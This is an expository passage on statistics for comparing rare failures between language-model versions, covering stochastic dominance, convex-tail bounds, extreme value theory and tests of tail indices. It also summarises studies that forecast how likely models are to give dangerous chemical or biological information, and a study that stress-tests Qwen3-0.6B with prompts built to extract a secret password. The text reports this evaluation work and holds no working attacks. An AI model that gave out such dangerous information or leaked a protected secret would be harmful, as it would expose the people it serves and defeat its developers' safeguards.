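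Exact dominance is hard to establish from a sample because it has to hold all the way into the tail. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) test a relaxed version in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. For first-order dominance, they measure the squared gap between two models' quantiles and calculate the share of the total squared gap that contradicts the claimed order. For second-order dominance, they do the same with tail averages, each multiplied by the fraction of outcomes it covers. The resulting violation ratio is 0 if the claimed dominance holds everywhere and 1 if the reverse dominance does.

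To rank several models, they average each model's violation ratios against all the others. Their significance tests assume that scores are bounded and have smooth densities, and use a normal approximation for large samples. They estimate the variance for this approximation by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed scores. These samples cannot contain a score above the observed maximum, so if the observed scores include no failures, the bootstrap samples won't either.

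The violation ratio can also hide rare failures that are in the data. In the example of groups A and B, only group B has failures, yet the second-order violation ratio for the claim that B is safer is about 0.0000004, which the relaxed test would treat as almost perfect dominance. The ratio is this small because differences over the whole distribution far outweigh a difference that affects one output in 1,000.

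Nitsure and colleagues compared twelve models on 5,000 instructions. They combined eight automatic measures of how well each answer matched a reference answer. They also ranked the models by mean win rate, which counts wins over other models but ignores the margins. These are the ranks of five models, with 1 the best:

| Model | Mean win rate | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, using ChatGPT's scores |
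|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Llama 7B | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

Flan-T5 ranks in the middle by mean win rate but last by second-order dominance. The researchers attribute this to win rates ignoring how bad a model's worst answers are. But Flan-T5 already ranks eleventh by first-order dominance, which uses every quantile, so much of the disagreement may come from win rates ignoring margins in general. The result is a good reason to distrust win rates, but it gives little information about failures that occur once in 10,000 answers.

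In a second experiment, with about 200,000 text completions from each of five models, the first-order and second-order rankings of toxicity agreed, with few exceptions. The choice of text to score affected the rankings more. On toxic prompts, Llama 2 70B ranked fourth when the classifier scored only the completions, and first when it scored the prompts and completions together.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, builds on this work by asking whether models with similar means and tail averages can still differ in the shape of their tails. Zhou gave four models 30,000 prompts each and scored their completions for toxicity. Zhou treated two models as similar only if the intervals for their differences in mean and tail average both fell within preset limits, so a small sample could not make two models look alike. No claimed difference in tail shape passed the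 study's checks.

### What a convex tail adds

An assumption about the shape of the tail can give limits beyond the data without specifying a particular distribution. In *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, Lam and Mottet (2015) assume that the density of scores is convex beyond some threshold, meaning that it falls more and more gradually and has no bumps. Normal, exponential and Pareto distributions all have this property far enough into the tail.

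The method first estimates the tail probability, the density and the density's slope at the threshold. It then finds the convex tail consistent with those estimates that makes the outcome of interest as likely as possible. This search is manageable because a few straight line segments can describe or closely approach the worst case.

In one test, Lam and Mottet drew 200 scores from a known distribution and tried to limit the probability of a score between 4 and 5, where the sample had none. The true probability was 0.21%. A fitted tail of the kind used in extreme value theory gave an upper limit of 0.11%, which was too low, while the convex method gave 0.88%. They then repeated the convex method on 100 new samples, for this range and others further out:

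| Range of scores | True probability | Average upper limit | Limit divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 0.21% | 1.03% | 5 |
| 6 to 7 | 0.012% | 0.43% | 36 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.00035% | 0.23% | 660 |

The limit was above the true probability in 94 of the 100 samples for the nearest range and in all 100 for the other two. It becomes loose further beyond the threshold because convexity guarantees only a slow fall in the density, and the true density in this test fell much faster. If the tail probability at the threshold is β, a convex density at a distance d beyond it can be as high as β/(2d), unless the estimated height and slope rule that out.

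Convexity helps even less with the probability of exceeding an extreme severity when scores have no maximum, because a convex tail can extend at low density to arbitrarily high scores. If the tail's height and slope at the threshold match those of an exponential tail, up to half of β can lie beyond any given severity.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 scores exceed the threshold. Even if the evaluator knew β, the height and the slope exactly, convexity would still allow 50 outputs per 100,000 to exceed any given severity, however high. If no score exceeded some higher threshold, the exact binomial limit for outputs beyond it is 3.0 per 100,000, and the same limit applies at every greater severity. Convexity is therefore most useful for ranges just beyond a small sample.

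Further constraints can tighten the result. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (2023) combines a shape condition with other information about the distribution. If the constraints are jointly correct with 95% confidence, the worst case that satisfies them is an upper limit with at least 95% confidence in large samples. This guarantee fails if the assumed shape is wrong.

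Language model scores can violate the convexity assumption. In Zhou's study, among the most toxic 1% of Mistral-Nemo's completions, 9% scored above 0.95 and only 5% scored between 0.9 and 0.95. A convex tail can't rise like this near the top of the scale. A model with a rare, separate way of failing could produce a similar bump at high severity, and the bump would not show up in a sample with no such failures.

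## What does extreme value theory add, and how are two tails compared?

If we assume only that a tail is convex, the upper limit on a probability can be hundreds of times higher than the true value. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample, uses a stronger assumption about the tail's shape to estimate the probability of severities that the sample never reached. An evaluator can then compare how often two model versions will produce a disastrous output before either has produced one, provided the assumption still holds that far beyond the data.

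### The limit theorem

An exceedance is a score above a chosen threshold u, and its excess is its distance above u. In the mid-1970s James Pickands, and separately Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan, proved that the excesses of most common distributions approach a single family of shapes as the threshold rises. For a high enough u,

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The right-hand side is the tail of the generalized Pareto distribution. The scale σ sets the size of a typical excess and can change with the threshold u. The tail index ξ determines how slowly the tail decays and is the same at every threshold. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). According to the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, the largest error in this approximation, over all y, shrinks to zero as u approaches the highest possible score.

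If ξ is negative, the tail ends at u − σ/ξ. A uniform distribution, for example, has ξ = −1. Exponential and normal distributions have ξ = 0. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and falls like x^(−1/ξ). The variance is infinite if ξ is above 1/2, and the mean is also infinite if ξ is above 1. *ANOVEX* (Girard, Opitz and Usseglio-Carleve, 2024) cites estimates of ξ close to 1 for insurance claims after tornadoes and above 1/2 for the areas burnt by wildfires.

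The method still requires an assumption, but about the tail rather than the whole distribution. Ordinary scores may follow any pattern, but the tail must have settled into a regular shape by the threshold the evaluator uses. The theorem doesn't show how high that threshold has to be. A kind of failure that is missing from the sample is also missing from the fitted tail, so the earlier impossibility argument still applies.

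The theorem fails for some distributions. Suppose P(X > x) = 1/ln x for every x above e (about 2.72). The chance that a score above u also exceeds u² is then ln u / ln u², which is 1/2 for every u. Half of the scores above 1,000 are therefore above a million, and half of those above a million are above a trillion. The excesses spread out too fast for any choice of σ and ξ to describe them.

Capped scores are a more likely problem for an evaluator. If one output in 1,000 gets the maximum score of 100, nearly every score above a high enough threshold is exactly 100, and no generalized Pareto distribution has such a spike. Zhou argues that the usual fitting method then gives a tail index close to −1, because it fits a uniform distribution between the threshold and the cap. Grades that take only a few values, such as those in steps of 0.25, also violate the theorem's conditions.

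### From a sample to a tail probability

To estimate a tail probability, the evaluator chooses a threshold u and records the share of scores above it. The next step is to find the σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For a severity x above u, the estimate is then

P(X > x) ≈ (share above u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Suppose two groups of users both exceed u in 1% of conversations, and both have σ = 1. Group A has ξ = 0 and group B has ξ = 0.2. Their tails are almost the same near the threshold and very different further out:

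| Distance above u | Group A, per million | Group B, per million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 | 3,679 | 4,019 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1,353 | 1,859 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 67 | 313 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 41 | about 90 |

Ten units above u, group A's probability is 0.01 × e^(−10), or about 4.5 in ten million. Group B's is 0.01 × 3^(−5), or about 410 in ten million.

With 100,000 conversations per group, the expected number of scores that high is 0.05 for group A and 4 for group B. A difference between 0 and 4 is not significant under the coin-toss test. The fitted tails use all roughly 1,000 exceedances in each group, so they can provide an estimate of the ratio.

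That estimate is very uncertain. Even if both tails are exactly generalized Pareto and the fitted values equal the true ones, a rough 95% interval for the ratio is about 12 to 6,000. Raising group A's tail index by one standard error (only 0.03) and adjusting σ to fit the same data nearly triples group A's probability at ten units. The interval doesn't account for the possibility that the tails change shape beyond the data.

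### The Hill estimator

For heavy tails there is a simpler estimate of ξ. If the tail falls like x^(−1/ξ), then for any r above 1

P(X/u > r, given X > u) = r^(−1/ξ).

The logarithm of X/u therefore follows an exponential distribution with mean ξ, so the evaluator can estimate ξ by averaging these logarithms. Bruce Hill proposed this in 1975. With the scores in descending order, X₁ being the largest, the estimator uses the top k scores and takes the next one as the threshold:

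ξ̂ = (1/k) × [ln(X₁/Xₖ₊₁) + ln(X₂/Xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(Xₖ/Xₖ₊₁)].

The Hill estimator is the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ when the tail is exactly a power law (Padoan and Stupfler, 2020, *Joint inference on extreme expectiles for multivariate heavy-tailed distributions*). With k exceedances, its standard error is about ξ/√k, compared with (1 + ξ)/√k for the generalized Pareto fit. At ξ = 0.5, the Hill estimator's standard error is a third as large.

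The extra precision comes from assuming a heavy tail with no offset. Adding 100 to every severity score leaves the shape of the tail unchanged but brings the ratios between scores closer to 1, which lowers the Hill estimate. The generalized Pareto fit doesn't have this problem because it uses only distances from the threshold. Leimenstoll and Schienle (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes Under General Conditions*, shift their data until the tail looks like a power law, then apply the Hill estimator.

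The Hill estimator can mislead, as the hypothetical sample of 1,000 outputs from the start shows. Its ten worst scores run from 20 to 95, and the next is 10. The Hill estimate from those ten is 1.47, which would imply an infinite mean, and extrapolating from it gives a 0.13% chance of a score above 200, even though the scale ends at 100. The estimate can never be negative, so an evaluator who uses only this estimator can't tell from it that the tail is bounded. With only the five worst scores, the estimate falls to 0.56.

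### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold gives many exceedances, but the tail may not yet have reached its limiting shape. A high one reduces this bias but leaves few exceedances and a large standard error. Suppose P(X > x) = (1 + x)^(−2), so that the true tail index is 0.5, and the sample has 100,000 scores. The Hill estimator then gives these results:

| Top scores used | Average estimate | Approximate standard error |
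|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

With the top 10,000 scores, a typical 95% interval runs from 0.63 to 0.65 and excludes the true value. With the top 100, a typical interval includes the true value but is wider, running from about 0.4 to 0.6.

This distribution is exactly generalized Pareto, so a generalized Pareto fit would have almost no bias. For other distributions, the fit can be biased. A normal distribution has ξ = 0 in the limit, but just above its 99% quantile the tail is shaped as if ξ were about −0.13, and even above the 99.9999% quantile as if ξ were −0.04. A fit at these thresholds would probably predict a maximum score, although a normal distribution has no maximum.

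Statisticians usually handle the bias by assuming that k grows slowly enough with the sample size for the bias to vanish faster than the standard error. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *High-dimensional inference for extreme value indices*, impose a condition of this kind. It guarantees good behaviour in very large samples, but an evaluator with 100,000 scores can't use it to choose k. Hoga (2019), in *Where does the tail begin?*, proposes choosing k with scoring rules, which forecasters use to grade predicted distributions against outcomes. Leimenstoll and Schienle's procedure picks the k that minimizes the largest gap between the fitted power law and the observed top scores.

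A common check is to repeat the fit at several thresholds. If the excesses over u are generalized Pareto, then those over a higher threshold v are too, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u). The estimates of ξ should therefore stay roughly constant as the threshold rises above u. Zhou requires them to change by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentage points of the sample.

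This rule is strict for small samples. With 30,000 scores, moving from the 97% to the 99% quantile reduces the number of exceedances from 900 to 300. If ξ is 0, its estimate changes by more than 0.05 about 29% of the time by chance. The stated error rate also no longer holds if an evaluator tries many thresholds and reports the one with the clearest difference between groups. It is safer to fix the rule for choosing the threshold before looking at the comparison.

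### Equal index, equal quantile or equal probability

Testing whether two tails are equal can mean testing whether the groups have the same tail index, the same extreme quantile, or the same tail probability at a given severity.

Two groups can have equal tail indices and still differ in risk. Suppose both groups have a power-law tail with ξ = 0.2, but group B's scores are all twice as high as group A's. Group B's extreme quantiles are then also twice as high, and its probability of exceeding any given high severity is 2⁵ = 32 times group A's. A test of equal indices would correctly find no difference. Girard and colleagues note that multiplying a heavy-tailed variable by any positive factor leaves its tail index unchanged.

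Two groups with the same quantile can also have different risks further into the tail. In the worked comparison, both groups have the same 99% quantile, u, and therefore the same probability of exceeding u, but their probabilities of exceeding u + 10 differ by a factor of 90.

Conversely, a difference in tail index may not matter in practice. Suppose group A still exceeds u in 1% of conversations, but group B does so in only one in 100,000. Group B has the heavier tail, but it is safer than group A at every severity from u to about 13.4 units above u. Beyond that, group B is less safe, but each group exceeds that severity only once in 68 million conversations.

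If outcomes at or above a particular severity count as failures, the evaluator needs to compare tail probabilities at that severity. Quantiles are more useful for deciding how bad an outcome to prepare for at a given frequency. The tail index matters mainly for extrapolation, since it determines whether the ratio of the two groups' tail probabilities keeps growing as severity rises.

### Testing for equal tail indices

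The simplest test compares two Hill estimates from independent samples, each based on the top k scores. Since each has a standard error of about ξ/√k, the statistic is

T = √k × (ξ̂₁ − ξ̂₂) / √(ξ̂₁² + ξ̂₂²).

If the indices are equal and the bias is negligible, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. With k = 500 and estimates of 0.30 and 0.25, T is 2.9. Mougeot and Tribouley (2008), in *Procedure of test to compare the tail indices*, developed a nonparametric alternative and worked out how large a difference between the indices must be for the test to detect it.

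The standard error ξ/√k is wrong if successive scores in a log depend on one another, and the correct one is hard to estimate. Hoga (2018), in *Detecting Tail Risk Differences in Multivariate Time Series*, avoids estimating it by self-normalization. The version that Leimenstoll and Schienle use first calculates the difference D(t) between the two groups' Hill estimates from the first fraction t of the data, for every t from 0.2 to 1. It then divides the squared final difference by a measure of how much D(t) fluctuated along the way:

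T = D(1)² / ∫ t² [D(t) − D(1)]² dt.

Dependence between scores increases both the numerator and the denominator, so its effect largely cancels. The test rejects equal indices at the 5% level when T exceeds 55.44, a threshold found by simulation.

Leimenstoll and Schienle tried this test on simulated samples of 10,000 from Student's t-distributions, using the top 500 values. These distributions have heavy tails, with ξ equal to 1 divided by the number of degrees of freedom. For two independent variables, the results were:

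| True tail indices | Samples in which the test rejected equality |
|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 4.6% |
| 1/2 and 1/3 | 89.2% |
| 1/2 and 1/4 | 98.5% |
| 1/3 and 1/3 | 3.6% |
| 1/3 and 1/4 | 49.0% |

The test missed the difference between tail indices of 1/3 and 1/4 about half the time, partly because these tails have not reached their limiting shape at the top 5%. At that point they fall as if their indices were about 0.47 and 0.42, a difference of 0.05 instead of 0.083.

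Bias can also cause false alarms. When one variable partly drove the other, the two had the same tail index in theory, but the test rejected equality in 11% to 19% of samples instead of 5%. Sums of random variables tend to reach their limiting tail slowly, which probably explains the excess.

One system's tail can also be compared across time. *Time-Varying Tails* (2026) presents a test of whether a tail index stays constant. The test estimates the index at successive dates and adds up the squared deviations from a constant level, giving more weight to the more precise estimates.

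The classical way to compare many groups is a Wald test, which combines all the differences between estimates into one statistic. Chen and Zhou show in simulations that this works badly when there are many groups, because the number of groups has to be small compared with k, not with the full sample. Their test uses only the largest relative deviation from the average estimate. With 50 groups and the top 100 scores from each, one group's estimate has to be about 34% above or below the average to be significant at the 5% level. Another version allows for groups whose extreme scores tend to occur together.

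### A test that does not estimate the index

Yang (2026), in *Testing Tail-Index Homogeneity via Exceedance—Covariate Independence*, tests whether the tail index is the same across users without estimating it for anyone. Suppose that for a user with characteristics x, the probability of a score above y is approximately κ(x) · y^(−1/ξ(x)) when y is large. Here κ(x) determines how often that kind of user has extreme scores. For a score above a threshold w, the chance that it also exceeds rw is

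κ(x)(rw)^(−1/ξ(x)) / [κ(x)w^(−1/ξ(x))] = r^(−1/ξ(x)).

The factor κ(x) cancels, so if everyone has the same tail index, the ratio of an extreme score to the threshold doesn't depend on the user's characteristics, even if some users have extreme scores far more often than others.

The test keeps the scores above a high threshold and takes the logarithm of each score's ratio to that threshold. It then measures the dependence between these logarithms and the users' characteristics with distance covariance, which is zero only when two variables are independent. To get a p-value, the evaluator shuffles the logarithms among the users many times and counts how often the dependence is at least as strong as in the original data. This would make the test exact if the logarithms and characteristics were exactly independent under the null hypothesis, but they are independent only in the limit as the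 threshold rises, so the choice of threshold still matters.

A high threshold also tends to remove the users whose scores are needed for the comparison. If groups A and B were the same size, 99% of the scores more than ten units above u would come from group B. Yang therefore offers a balanced version of the test that takes about the same number of top scores from each of two sets of users. This version uses a fifth of the data to find a split likely to separate heavy tails from lighter ones, then runs the test on the rest.

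In simulations where the tail index depended on an interaction between two characteristics, the balanced version was the most powerful of four tests when the differences were large. A regression-based test that treated each characteristic separately had little power there. When the index changed linearly with a single characteristic, the regression tests were somewhat better at detecting large differences.

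Yang also analysed 24,944 French motor insurance policies with claims. The 95% quantile of claim size was about 6% higher for each standard-deviation increase in a driver's *bonus-malus* rating, which rises with past claims. But none of the four tests rejected a common tail index, whether they used the top 1,247 claims or the top 624. The data are therefore consistent with drivers who differ in the size of their extreme claims but not in how slowly the tail dies away.

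Yang cautions that this does not establish equal indices. Estimates of the common index ranged from 0.81 to 0.85. If the 1,247 claims were split equally between two groups, their indices would have to differ by about 0.13 for a comparison of Hill estimates to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A difference of 0.13 changes the estimated claim by a factor of 100^0.13, or about 1.8, when extrapolating to an event 100 times rarer than a claim above the threshold. The balanced test's p-value also depends on the random split, and ranged from 0.13 to 0.71 in ten repetitions with the top 1,247 claims.

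### Comparing extreme quantiles

For a heavy tail, the Weissman estimator extrapolates from a high observed score to a more extreme quantile. In a sample of n scores, the estimate of the score exceeded with probability p is

Xₖ₊₁ × (k/(np))^ξ̂.

With 100,000 scores and k = 1,000, estimating the score exceeded once in a million uses means extrapolating by a factor of 10,000 in probability. The estimate is 6.3 times the threshold if ξ̂ is 0.20 and 10 times the threshold if ξ̂ is 0.25.

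ANOVEX, the test by Girard and colleagues, estimates several extreme quantiles in each group this way. It takes their logarithms and divides the variance between groups by the variance between quantile levels. A large ratio is evidence that the tails differ. Since the quantiles depend on both the threshold score and the tail index, the test can detect a difference in either. But every quantile for a group comes from the same two estimates, so adding quantile levels doesn't add data.

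The test relies on a large-sample approximation, so its actual false-alarm rate can differ from the chosen level. Girard and colleagues give a formula for the actual rate when two groups have identical power-law tails. For a test at the 5% level that uses the top 100 scores from each group and the ten levels exceeded about once to ten times per sample, the actual rate is 6.2%. The groups must also be roughly similar in size, which may rule out comparing a small group of users with everyone else.

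Other tests compare quantities that depend on both how common and how severe extreme outcomes are. Hoga derives tests for extreme tail averages as well as quantiles, and Padoan and Stupfler test expectiles. The 99% expectile is the score at which the distances to higher scores make up 1% of the total distance to all scores. Unlike a quantile, it rises if the worst outputs become more severe. Expectiles exist only if the mean is finite, so ξ must be below 1, and one of Padoan and Stupfler's two estimation methods requires ξ to be below 1/2.

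### How many exceedances a comparison needs

For a generalized Pareto fit, the estimated tail index has a variance of about (1 + ξ)²/m, where m is the number of exceedances and ξ is above −1/2. The difference between two independent groups with similar indices therefore has a standard error of (1 + ξ)√(2/m). To have power 1 − β in a two-sided test at level α, the true difference Δξ has to be at least z_α/2 + z_β standard errors. (Each z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with the probability in its subscript.) Solving for m gives

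m ≥ 2(z_α/2 + z_β)²(1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)².

For 80% power at the 5% level, the two values are 1.96 and 0.84. With ξ near 0 and a difference of 0.10, m is 2 × 2.8² / 0.01, or about 1,570 per group. These are the requirements for several differences:

| True difference in ξ | Exceedances per group | Trials per group, top 5% | Trials per group, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 | 628,000 |
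| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 | 157,000 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 | 39,300 |

Heavier tails require more exceedances. At ξ = 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 3,500 per group. Zhou treats the formula as a minimum because a cautious evaluator may require more than a significant difference. Zhou's rule requires that the two groups' confidence intervals not overlap and that the estimated difference exceed 0.10. In simulations with 1,570 exceedances per group, this rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only 46% of the time. The detection rate reached 80% when the true difference was about 0.15.

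A difference too small to detect reliably can still matter. If group B's tail index were 0.1 instead of 0.2, its probability of exceeding u by more than ten units would still be about 22 times group A's, but a test with 393 exceedances per group would usually miss the difference.

For the original groups, with indices of 0 and 0.2, a more exact calculation gives 480 exceedances per group, or 48,000 conversations with the threshold at the top 1%. Counting scores more than ten units above u would take about 190,000 conversations per group for the same power. But if the evaluator had decided in advance to count scores more than five units above u, an exact comparison of the two counts would need only about 50,000 per group, with no assumption about the tail. Fitting the tails therefore barely reduces the number of conversations needed to detect that these groups differ, but it does estimate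 how far apart they are at severities that neither sample reached.

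## Do tail extrapolations hold up on language models?

Researchers can test whether a fitted tail keeps its shape beyond the data by fitting it to a small part of a large set of queries and checking the forecast against the rest. Jones and colleagues did this with four Claude models, and their main forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. Forecasts with errors that large are far too imprecise to rank two versions whose risks differ threefold.

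### A line through the ten riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the n queries a model will receive after release. A model may refuse all 1,000 dangerous requests in an evaluation, but each request still has some elicitation probability, perhaps one in a billion. The forecast extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities, which show how close the model came to failing.

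Probabilities cannot exceed 1, which makes it hard to extend a trend in them. Jones and colleagues therefore turn each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 10⁻⁹ has a score of −3.03, and a probability of one half has a score of 0.37.

The method assumes that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the fraction scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

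log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b.

This is the same as assuming a generalized Pareto tail with an index of 0 on the transformed scale. Jones and colleagues fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.

Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. The fraction above Q is 1/n, so log(1/n) = aQ + b. Since log(1/n) is −log n, solving for Q gives

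Q = −(log n + b) / a.

The solution printed in the paper has log n − b instead of log n + b, apparently because of a sign error. The last step converts the score Q back to a probability using p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose the fitted line puts the elicitation probability that one query in 100 exceeds at 10⁻¹², and the one that one query in 1,000 exceeds at 10⁻⁹. The exponent has shrunk from 12 to 9, and on a straight line it shrinks by the same quarter with each further tenfold increase:

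| Number of queries, n | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5.6 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 115,000 |

Here a is about −8.0 and b is about −31.2. With the printed sign, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 99.5%, so the published forecasts presumably used the correct formula.

The highest elicitation probability in a particular deployment also depends on which queries happen to arrive. Even if the line in this example were exactly right, the highest probability among 100,000 queries could easily be as low as 1 in 900,000 or as high as 1 in 1,600. If two identical models received separate sets of 100,000 queries, their highest probabilities would differ at least tenfold about 30% of the time.

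### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help without refusing. They measured the probability that the tested model would answer with one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each, which is the model before its training as an assistant.

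The researchers fitted the line to evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 requests and forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to −log p, using every query in the evaluation set instead of only the ten riskiest. They ran similar tests on other quantities, with these average errors in orders of magnitude (so that 1 means a factor of ten):

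| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Chance that at least one answer is the fixed sentence, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of requests where a key word's probability passes a threshold, from 1,000 requests | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Highest probability of a harmful answer, estimated by sampling | 0.17 | not available |
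| Highest probability of a misaligned multiple-choice answer | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The line did better than the log-normal fit in every case where the table includes both. For the fixed sentence, it underestimated the worst-query risk in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that is not ready.

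The error of 1.7 in the first row corresponds to a factor of 50. The error falls from 2.0 with 100 evaluation requests to 1.3 with 1,000, which is still a factor of about 20. The errors are also very uneven. Forecasts came within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

The small errors in the last two rows partly reflect an easier task. When the highest probability is already near 1, a forecast cannot be much too high, and even forecasting 0.6 instead of 0.9 is an error of only 0.18. The sampling test also extrapolated less far, to at most 10,000 requests. The line still improved the forecasts in that test, since predicting that the highest probability in the evaluation set would not rise gave a larger error, 0.47.

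### Ranking two versions

A threefold difference in risk is 0.48 orders of magnitude, much less than the typical error for the fixed sentence. If the forecasts for an old and a new version have independent, normally distributed errors with an average size of 1.7 orders of magnitude, they would rank the two versions correctly only 56% of the time. Choosing the normal distribution to match the 72% of forecasts within a factor of ten raises this to 64%. With 1,000 evaluation requests and an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, the two risks would have to differ by nearly four orders of magnitude for the forecasts to rank them correctly 95% of the time.

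These calculations may be too pessimistic if the evaluator gives both versions the same queries, because some of the errors would cancel. Jones and colleagues report the errors of single forecasts, not of differences between models, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

They ran one direct test of ranking, using forecasts to pick whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.5 Haiku would write the more dangerous request for a fixed budget, when each Sonnet request cost 10 to 100 times as much. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and evaluation size, the forecasts picked the right model 63% of the time. Always picking the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the true risks differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The test compared two models writing requests, not two versions of the model answering them, but an evaluator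 ranking versions would also have to rely on two uncertain forecasts.

Measuring the probability of one fixed sentence also makes it harder to compare versions. A new version may give the same dangerous information in different words or start its answers with a different phrase. The probability of the exact sentence could then fall by orders of magnitude even if the model gives harmful help just as often.

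Angell and colleagues criticise this substitute and estimate the probability of any harmful answer instead. They then forecast without fitting a tail. If F(τ) is the fraction of evaluated queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

They tested this on 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests, using 30% to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the second set was only a little more than twice as large as the first. Each request had 25 paraphrases, so nearly every request had some in both sets. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any τ above the highest probability in the evaluation set, however many queries follow. The experiment supports measuring harmful answers directly, but it does not test extrapolation far beyond the data.

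### When the line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the straight-line forecast on real user prompts. They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the median forecast was too low by a factor of 5 to 246.

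Each of those factors comes from the deployment size where the model's forecast did worst, so they overstate the typical error. The evaluation set is also very small. Its ten highest scores make up almost a quarter of its 44 prompts, compared with 1% of a set of 1,000.

For a comparison, the variation in error between models matters more than the average error. If every forecast were too low by the same factor, that factor would cancel in the ratio of two forecasts. But among the Gemma 3 models, the forecasts were too low by a factor of 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next smallest and 246 for the largest, with no trend that could be used to correct them.

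The direction of the error can also change. With 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts were too high on average for four of five scores, including response length and toxicity. They think some of these scores level off near an upper limit that the line does not account for.

Their theory separates three sources of error:

- **Noise in the top scores.** The ten highest scores vary by chance, and the usual way of fitting the line makes the forecast too high on average. For an exactly straight tail and a deployment ten times the size of the evaluation, the average overestimate is the same as if the deployment had 2.2 times as many queries as it really does.
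- **Curvature.** If the true tail bends upward or downward, a straight line will drift away from it. The direction depends on the model.
- **A missing kind of query.** Some dangerous queries may be too rare to appear in the evaluation but common enough to appear after release. The line then describes only the other queries, and the forecast can be far too low.

The last problem can arise even when the evaluation queries closely resemble the deployment queries overall. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even when two score distributions are almost identical by common measures of overall difference, their highest scores can differ by an arbitrarily large amount if the deployment is large enough.

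### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method, because part of the error comes from the model's own tail. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the evaluation set, measure its error on the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce the square of that error.

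A model could also become easier to predict by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore uses only the parts of each update that lower a risk score.

In the main language-model experiment, Qwen3-0.6B was instructed never to reveal a password and then given prompts meant to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. For passwords held out of training, the method cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold, or the error itself about eightfold. Training the model directly to keep the password secret, correcting the forecasts statistically, or doing both cut the squared error less than sixfold.

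The advantage was smaller in a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid rare traps. The new training cut the squared error 14-fold, while ordinary training to maximise the agent's reward cut it 15-fold. After a statistical correction to the forecasts, the reductions were 52-fold with the new training and 26-fold with ordinary training.

In the first attempts on toxic WildChat prompts, a penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour acted on the wrong part of the output, and the models the researchers checked answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count the improved forecasts from those runs as evidence. A version that changes the model as little as possible cut the squared error 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out sets. The models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

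This training could distort a comparison between versions if only the new one receives it. Suppose the old version's forecast is 20 times too low and the new version's is accurate. If the new version has a tenth of the old one's risk, its forecast will be twice the old one's.

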